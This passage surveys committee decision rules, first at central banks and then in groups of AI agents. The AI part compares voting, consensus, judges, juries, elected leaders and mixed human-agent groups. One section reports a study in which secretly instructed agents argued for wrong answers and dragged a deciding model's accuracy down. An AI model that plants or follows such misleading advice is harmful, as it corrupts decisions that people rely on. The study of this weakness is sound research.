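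The models also differ in how far rates move. They assume that news about the economy shifts every member's preferred rate by the same amount. If the current rate is 3 percent and higher inflation raises all five preferred rates by 0.75 points, simple majority raises the rate to 3.75 percent. Consensus raises it only to 3.25 percent, because the second-lowest member wants to stop there. A chair who sets the agenda can get 4.25 percent, which the median member prefers to staying at 3 percent. So the consensus model predicts infrequent, small changes, while a chair who wants higher rates than the median member can get large increases.

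### Fitting the models to real decisions

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia used the decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB), Sweden's Riksbank and the Federal Reserve. In these models, a member's preferred rate is

a + b × inflation + c × output + ε,

where a differs between members, unemployment can stand in for output, and ε is a random shock that affects everyone equally. Under consensus, the rate stays at q if q lies between the preferred rates of the two members at the ends of the range of inaction. With low and high preferred rates L and H before the shock, and a shock with standard deviation σ, the probability of this is

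Φ((q − L)/σ) − Φ((q − H)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the range is one point wide, q is in the middle and σ is half a point, the rate stays put 68 percent of the time. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of a, b, c and σ that make the observed decisions most probable under each model, and the researchers then compare how well the models fit.

The consensus model fitted best at all five banks, including those that formally decide by majority. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia infer that committees share unwritten rules even when their written rules differ.

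The inference is plausible, but a range of inaction can have other causes. Masciandaro notes that moving gradually may simply be good policy, because it avoids sharp reversals. He and Carlo Favaretto also simulated a committee that votes by simple majority and whose members feel losses more strongly than gains. That committee was also slow to change rates, even though it had no consensus norm.

### One governor, two regimes

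Comparing countries makes it hard to separate the effects of a committee's rules from those of the country's economy. Israel allows a better test, because a 2010 law moved interest-rate decisions from the governor to a committee, and Stanley Fischer was governor before and after the change. The committee formally decides by majority, with an extra vote for the governor to break ties. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2016), in *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking*, analysed 257 decisions made between 1995 and 2015.

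| | Governor decides | Committee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 190 | 67 |
| Rate unchanged | 40% | 72% |
| Standard deviation of changes, in percentage points | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Rate unchanged, Fischer's years only | 44% | 62% |

Some of the difference arose because the economy was calmer in the committee's years. Inflation was very volatile in the 1990s, the financial crisis fell in Fischer's first term, and from 2015 the rate stayed at 0.1 percent. To allow for economic conditions, the researchers estimated how a lone governor responded to inflation and unemployment and applied the result to the committee's years. This hypothetical governor changed rates more often, and by more, than the real committee did. A consensus committee facing the governors' conditions would have changed rates less often than they did, and would not have made their largest moves, of two points.

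This supports the view that committees are slower to move than individuals, even when a bare majority is enough. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni leave open whether committees also make worse decisions.

### How far can a chair go?

Transcripts show that the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee always adopts the chair's proposal, though about a third of meetings have at least one dissent. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) argue in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* that the chair proposes only what the others will accept, rather than dictating the decision.

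In their model, the chair proposes a rate, and a change needs the support of both the chair and a majority. If the committee rejects the proposal, the median member makes a counter-proposal with probability γ, and otherwise the chair proposes again. Talks may also break down, leaving the rate unchanged. When γ is zero, this is the agenda-setting model. For an intermediate range of γ, the committee of five with a median at 3 percent and a chair at 3.5 percent would raise a low rate only to 3 percent, cut a high one only to 3.5 percent, and leave anything in between alone. The chair can no longer exploit a low current rate to get 3.5 percent, because the median member wants an increase less than the chair does and can hold out. The possibility of a counter-proposal therefore restrains the chair even if nobody makes one.

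Riboni and Ruge-Murcia estimated the model on 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008, omitting three years in which the Federal Reserve targeted bank reserves instead of the interest rate. The intermediate version fitted best, both overall and for each of the five chairs (Arthur Burns, William Miller, Paul Volcker, Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke). They conclude that no chair can move far from the median view, whatever the chair's personality or reputation. The evidence for Miller comes from only 15 meetings, compared with 151 for Greenspan.

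The rival model was a dictator who sets the rate he or she prefers but ignores differences smaller than a quarter point. It predicted an unchanged rate at fewer than 7 percent of meetings, but the actual figure was 53 percent. It also predicted that the committee would reverse direction from one meeting to the next nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with an actual 3 percent. But this dictator responds fully to every piece of news. One who preferred to move gradually would also have left rates unchanged more often, so the test is weaker evidence against that kind of dictator.

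We also can't tell from the rates whether a chair wanted higher or lower rates than the median member, because both cases produce the same pattern. The study is compatible with earlier work that found chairs very influential. Henry Chappell and colleagues estimated that Burns had 40 to 50 percent of the voting weight on his committee, which is a large share but still leaves a chair needing other members' support.

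### Why chairs rarely lose

Other committees show a similar pattern, according to Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011), in *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance*.

| Central bank | Meetings | Meetings with dissent | Times the chair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 1997–2010 | 157 | 59% | 2 |
| Bank of Japan, 1998–2010 | 201 | 48% | 0 |
| Riksbank, 1999–2010 | 98 | 34% | 0 |

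Riboni and Ruge-Murcia trace disagreement to preferences, since some members worry more than others about high inflation. Claussen and colleagues assume that members share a goal but are each too sure of their own judgement. Suppose a chair initially favours 3.5 percent and an equally well-informed colleague favours 3. After an honest discussion, both should settle on 3.25. If each gives their own view three times the weight of the other's, the chair ends up at 3.375 and the colleague at 3.125, and more discussion won't close the gap.

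A well-calibrated chair could simply listen to advisers, but an overconfident one gives their advice too little weight. A committee that can reject the chair's proposals protects against extreme decisions, mainly because the chair moderates proposals in advance. The chair also has more staff and may know more than the other members, so the right to make the proposal gives the chair influence that a single vote would not.

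Both accounts predict that the chair will compromise before the vote and then win it, so the fact that chairs rarely lose isn't evidence for one over the other. The evidence for overconfidence in central banks is mostly indirect. In a survey of the Riksbank's board, members said that their colleagues had little influence on their judgement, as the theory predicts, though there could be other explanations.

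A chair may affect the appearance of agreement more than the quality of policy. *The Role of the Chairman in Setting Monetary Policy* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2008) simulated committees whose members share a goal but communicate imperfectly. Policy was only slightly worse when members tended to go along with the chair than when they voted for the rate they thought best. The chair's main effect was to reduce dissent. This fits Blinder and Morgan's finding that appointing a leader didn't improve student groups' interest-rate decisions.

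### Size and time

Maurin and Vidal (2012), in *Monetary Policy Deliberations*, examine how large a committee should be if its members share a goal but have limited time to talk. In their model, large committees generally do better with majority voting, and committees that need unanimity should be small.

The earlier group of nine helps explain why. Each member is right 70 percent of the time, and the majority is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose that at each step, one randomly chosen member persuades another to adopt his or her opinion, right or wrong. If members keep talking until all agree, the committee is right only 70 percent of the time, because each member's initial opinion is equally likely to become everyone's.

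Reaching full agreement also takes much longer in a large group. A committee of nine that starts with a six-to-three split needs about 42 such exchanges on average. A committee of 21 that starts at 14 to 7, the same proportions, needs about 258. Under unanimity, if the meeting ends before everyone agrees, the committee keeps the status quo.

Members who gave reasons and judged them well would do better than this. Maurin and Vidal also find that quotas between a majority and unanimity help when the staff's proposals are less reliable or one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

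### The rule on paper and the rule in use

*How do central banks make decisions? (2022)* applied Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's later model to the Bank of Canada. The model fitted the data best with an intermediate chance of counter-proposals, as it had for the Federal Reserve, although the Bank of Canada decides by consensus and the Federal Reserve votes.

Unwritten norms may explain the resemblance. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, recalled that in his time only two members could dissent at a meeting without seeming to rebel against the chair. With twelve voters, that limit means the chair needs ten votes, although the formal quota is seven. Such norms can weaken, as in December 2025, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a quarter point with three dissents. One dissenter wanted a larger cut and two wanted none.

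Published votes can also hide what members think. In an example from Gerlach-Kristen, the chair favours a rate of 1.7 percent and two colleagues favour 2.15 and 2.3. Rates move in quarter points, and each colleague will accept a proposal within 0.2 points of their own view. If everyone votes for the nearest available rate, 2.25 percent wins by two to one. If the chair instead proposes 2 percent, the colleague who favours 2.15 accepts it. The published vote is then two to one for 2 percent, although every member's view is closer to another available rate.

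Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that Federal Reserve members became less inclined to dissent from the chair after learning in 1993 that transcripts of their discussions would become public with a five-year delay.

Some boards give outsiders little chance to challenge the chair. Gai (2023), in *The Governance of Monetary Policy*, a background report for a review of the Reserve Bank of Australia, criticised the bank's board for choosing "captains of society" with little regard for their knowledge of economics. Power lay with the bank's own members and the Treasury's representative. Gai warns that outsiders on such committees may leave others to gather information, which can make the consensus they reach superficial. A strong bias towards the status quo makes this worse, because members have less reason to study a decision that probably won't change anything.

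Australia has since moved rate decisions to a separate Monetary Policy Board, which began work in March 2025 and publishes the number of votes on each side without naming the members. In July 2025 it left the rate unchanged by six votes to three, a split the old board would not have published.

The formal rule still matters when a committee is closely divided. In August 2025, four of the Bank of England's nine members voted to keep the rate at 4.25 percent, four voted for a quarter-point cut and one for a half-point cut. No option had a majority, so the committee voted again. The member who had wanted a half-point cut switched to the quarter-point cut, which passed five to four. The quarter-point cut was also the median member's choice in the first vote.

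## Decision protocols in groups of AI agents

Central banks differ in so many ways besides their rules that it is hard to tell what the rules do. Groups of AI agents avoid much of this problem. Each agent is a copy of a language model, a program that generates text, with its own role and record of the conversation. A control program sends the first agent a question, adds that agent's reply to the text it sends the second, and so on. At the end, the control program counts votes, checks whether the agents agree, or passes their answers to another copy of the model, which decides.

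Researchers can run the same agents on the same question under each protocol in turn. The agents don't remember earlier runs and have no careers to protect. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

### Voting and consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven protocols on six sets of test questions. In the main experiment, three copies of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, took on expert roles and discussed each question. In the four voting protocols, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved as many as it liked, or divided 25 points among them. In the three consensus protocols, one agent proposed an answer and the others agreed or suggested changes until more than half, more than 66 percent, or all of the agents agreed. With three agents, the first two thresholds both require two agents, so these two protocols were probably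 the same rule.

Voting scored on average 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on the three sets that mainly test reasoning, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the three that mainly test knowledge. The averages leave out approval voting, which often ended in a tie with no decision because agents approved nearly every answer. The researchers also tested a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

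| Question set | Small model, voting | Small model, consensus | Large model, voting | Large model, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding facts in a text) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (several reasoning steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
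| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Voting's lead on reasoning comes almost entirely from MuSR and SQuAD, since voting and consensus tied on StrategyQA. The MuSR gap disappears with the large model. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the small model failed to follow the instructions in the consensus discussions, so the gap is weak evidence about consensus. With the large model, voting's average lead on the reasoning sets shrinks to 4.4 points, all from SQuAD, and consensus leads on the knowledge sets by only 0.7 points.

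Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the text, and the agents should say so. Voting did better on questions with an answer, while consensus, especially when it had to be unanimous, did better on those without one. This resembles the effect of a high quota, which blocks more proposals, both right and wrong. Which protocol does better overall therefore depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable.

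The protocols differed in discussion length as well as decision rule. Agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, and the voting protocols took 3.38 rounds on average, compared with 1.42 for consensus. In a separate test on StrategyQA, making agents talk for longer before voting slightly lowered their accuracy, so the extra rounds may have put voting at a disadvantage.

When agents reach consensus in the first round, the later ones have mostly endorsed the first one's answer, which gives the first speaker some of a leader's power to propose. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by a few points when every agent had to write its own answer before seeing the others'. It rose by 7.4 points when voting agents could communicate only by seeing one another's answers from the previous round.

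### A judge who decides

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis from the same project, adds a designated decider and a set of hard maths problems. After three rounds, each agent writes a final answer. A new agent with no expert role then reads these answers and writes the group's answer, much like a leader who consults others before deciding.

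With the large model, the judge averaged 57.9 across the seven sets, while voting and consensus both averaged 56.4. A single copy of the model, asked to reason step by step, averaged 60.3. The difference was greatest in maths, where the single copy scored 26.7, consensus 23.2, the judge 19.2 and voting 12.0. Kaesberg suggests that agents that talk for too long can drift from the question. Small changes to the procedure, such as whether agents could see one another's ballots, made little difference.

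Other agents can also mislead a judge. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a deciding agent the opinions of five others, some of whom were secretly told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five were misleading, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 3 12B, dropped below 10 percent.

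The decider thus behaved much like a majority vote among its advisers. As with the leader who consulted, this can be sensible when the advisers are honest, but here the three advisers were deliberately misleading the decider.

The decider was also influenced by things unrelated to correctness, such as the length of an argument. A single misleading adviser did more damage when it wrote three paragraphs than when it wrote one sentence. On questions with clear evidence, the longer argument lowered the score of one of the more capable models by about 10 points. Most of the models in this study are now old, but a model trained to reason at length before answering was similarly vulnerable.

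### Do newer models give the same results?

Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared consensus and voting protocols using newer models as well as one from the Llama family. On 264 questions from three years of a legal reasoning competition, three agents decided whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code supported a given statement. The consensus protocol required unanimity, or two-thirds agreement if the agents ran out of time, and the voting protocol used rankings.

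| Model | Best single-agent method | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.5% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Voting did better with the two smaller models and consensus with the two larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that larger models use the discussion to find one another's errors, while smaller ones tend to accept whatever the first agent says.

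That is plausible, but the gaps between the protocols are only two to four points, or about six to eleven questions. Consensus also had no general advantage with the larger Llama model in Kaesberg's tests. A single agent beat both protocols for the weakest and the strongest model in the table.

Discussion can lead even capable agents to abandon a correct answer. In one case, all three agents were right in the first round, but in the second, one raised a mistaken objection and the other two accepted it. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly, while adding rounds lowered it.

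Another advantage of voting is that it leaves a record of disagreement. With mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70 percent of the time. Split votes, about a quarter of the total, were right only 48 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. An organisation could send the split decisions to a human expert. A consensus protocol makes this harder because the agents usually end up agreeing.

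### When a majority vote misses too much

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used much more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Juries had to find the faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced maths competition problems, where human annotators had marked about 780 such steps. The score combines the share of faulty steps a jury catches with the share of sound steps it doesn't flag.

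Each juror first listed faults independently. In one version, a single judge then read the solution and all the lists and wrote a final list. In the other, the jurors argued while a moderator, who couldn't see the problem or the solution, chose who spoke next. A fault was included in the final list if a majority of jurors endorsed it or if nobody contested it.

| Jury of four or five models | Best juror alone | Judge | Deliberation |
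|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, with GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| Same jury without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Large freely available models | 69.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Smaller freely available models | 65.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |

Juries scored much higher than their best member, except when that member was much better than the rest, in which case they gained little. Deliberation scored slightly higher than the judge in every jury, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error of about three points.

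Majority voting, which counted a step as faulty only if most jurors had flagged it, scored roughly 9 to 26 points below deliberation. The majority was nearly always right about the steps it flagged, but it caught only 38 to 63 percent of the faulty ones, because jurors rarely flagged the same step. Keeping every fault that any juror reported gave most of the benefit of having a jury, and it beat deliberation in two of the six juries compared.

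Sah and Stiglitz's argument about committees explains why. A committee needs a lower quota when its members tend to miss good projects, and these jurors tended to miss real faults. Suppose three jurors each independently catch 55 percent of faulty steps and wrongly flag 8 percent of sound ones.

| Votes needed to flag a step | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
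| One juror working alone | 55% | 8% | 69 |
| Two of three | 57% | 2% | 73 |
| One of three | 91% | 22% | 84 |

In the two juries of freely available models, changing the moderator of a deliberation moved the score by 2.6 to 3.7 points, while changing the judge moved it by more than 6. The judge's quality matters more because the judge reads the solution and writes the verdict.

Deliberation also helped when the jurors were copies of the same model. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after deliberating, 13 points more than the best of them alone. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the copies found different faults. Deliberation over all 200 solutions cost $12.35, while Claude Opus 4.6 working alone cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

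### Electing a leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with conflicting interests, unlike the experiments above, in which all the agents wanted the right answer. Eight agents shared a stock of 100 units, such as fish in a lake, for up to six rounds. In each round they privately chose how much to take, and the remainder then grew by a random factor between one and three, up to a maximum of 100. If the remainder doubled, each agent could take 6.25 units from a full stock without shrinking it. The game ended early if the stock fell too low.

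In some groups, a leader wrote a nonbinding policy for the round. The leader had one of four characters, ranging from altruistic to competitive. In other groups, four candidates with various characters proposed policies before every round, and the agents elected one by plurality vote. The table gives results for GPT-4o when its instructions encouraged honesty.

| Leader | Total harvest | Games that lasted all six rounds |
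|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 0% |
| Fixed, out for itself | 165 | 40% |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 80% |
| Fixed, wants everyone to do well | 221 | 90% |
| Average of the four fixed leaders | 167 | 53% |
| Elected | 179 | 63% |

Elected leaders did better than the average fixed leader, and across all the models their groups harvested 16.7 percent more. But they did worse here than the best fixed leader. The competitive leader did worse than no leader at all. An election is therefore useful mainly when a group doesn't know in advance who would lead well. The agents judged this well, giving most of their votes to candidates who cared about the group and often none to competitive ones.

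The groups differed in other ways too. Each group with an elected leader had four members with assigned characters, and the altruists among them often took very little, which helps preserve the stock whoever is in charge. Groups without a leader also had no written policy, so some of the benefit may have come from having a plan rather than a leader.

### Mixed groups of people and agents

When people and AI agents work together, the number of agents can affect what the group agrees on, even if nobody votes. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 24 participants in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, everyone described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. At the end, they measured how similar all the descriptions had become, with 1 meaning identical.

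| People | AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the group converge because they adapted to the people. With more agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents were three-quarters of the group, agreement was strong again, but because the people had adapted to the agents. Groups with few agents described the shape as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups made up mostly of agents listed triangles and squares.

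The agents started with similar wording and changed it less than people did, so they acted like a voting bloc even though no vote was held. In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, members who hardly change their position likewise pull the others towards them. People were less willing to copy a partner they thought was an AI, except in the group with the most agents. Yet people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents.

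The experiment seems to have had only one group for each mix, so the exact points where the pattern changes are uncertain. They also depend on the model. With a weaker model for the eight agents, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

An AI can also help a group decide without being a member. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a hidden profile, a task in which members have to pool scattered facts to find the best option. In 138 online groups, three people chose among three job candidates. For each candidate, each person knew four facts that everyone had and two that nobody else had. Members earned a bonus only if all three picked the best candidate.

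In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak or argue for another option when the group seemed to agree too soon. It didn't know the candidates' ratings or which one was best. It wrote to everyone in half of these groups and to each member privately in the other half.

| Facilitator | Groups in which all three chose correctly | Private facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of six |
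|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

The gain in correct decisions was large, but the groups did not mention most of the private facts. Only the groups with a shared facilitator revealed significantly more of them than groups without one. Groups with either kind of facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from better coordination rather than better information. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked the private one because it told each person something different.

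An earlier experiment by other researchers found that an AI facilitator made groups share more information but didn't reliably make them more accurate. Córdova and colleagues attribute their better result to a facilitator that chose when to step in and what kind of help to give. They didn't compare this facilitator with a trained human one. Their task was also easier than some hidden profiles, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, which gave the group a reason to talk. The three interviewers who all preferred Ben to Anna would have had no such disagreement to alert them.
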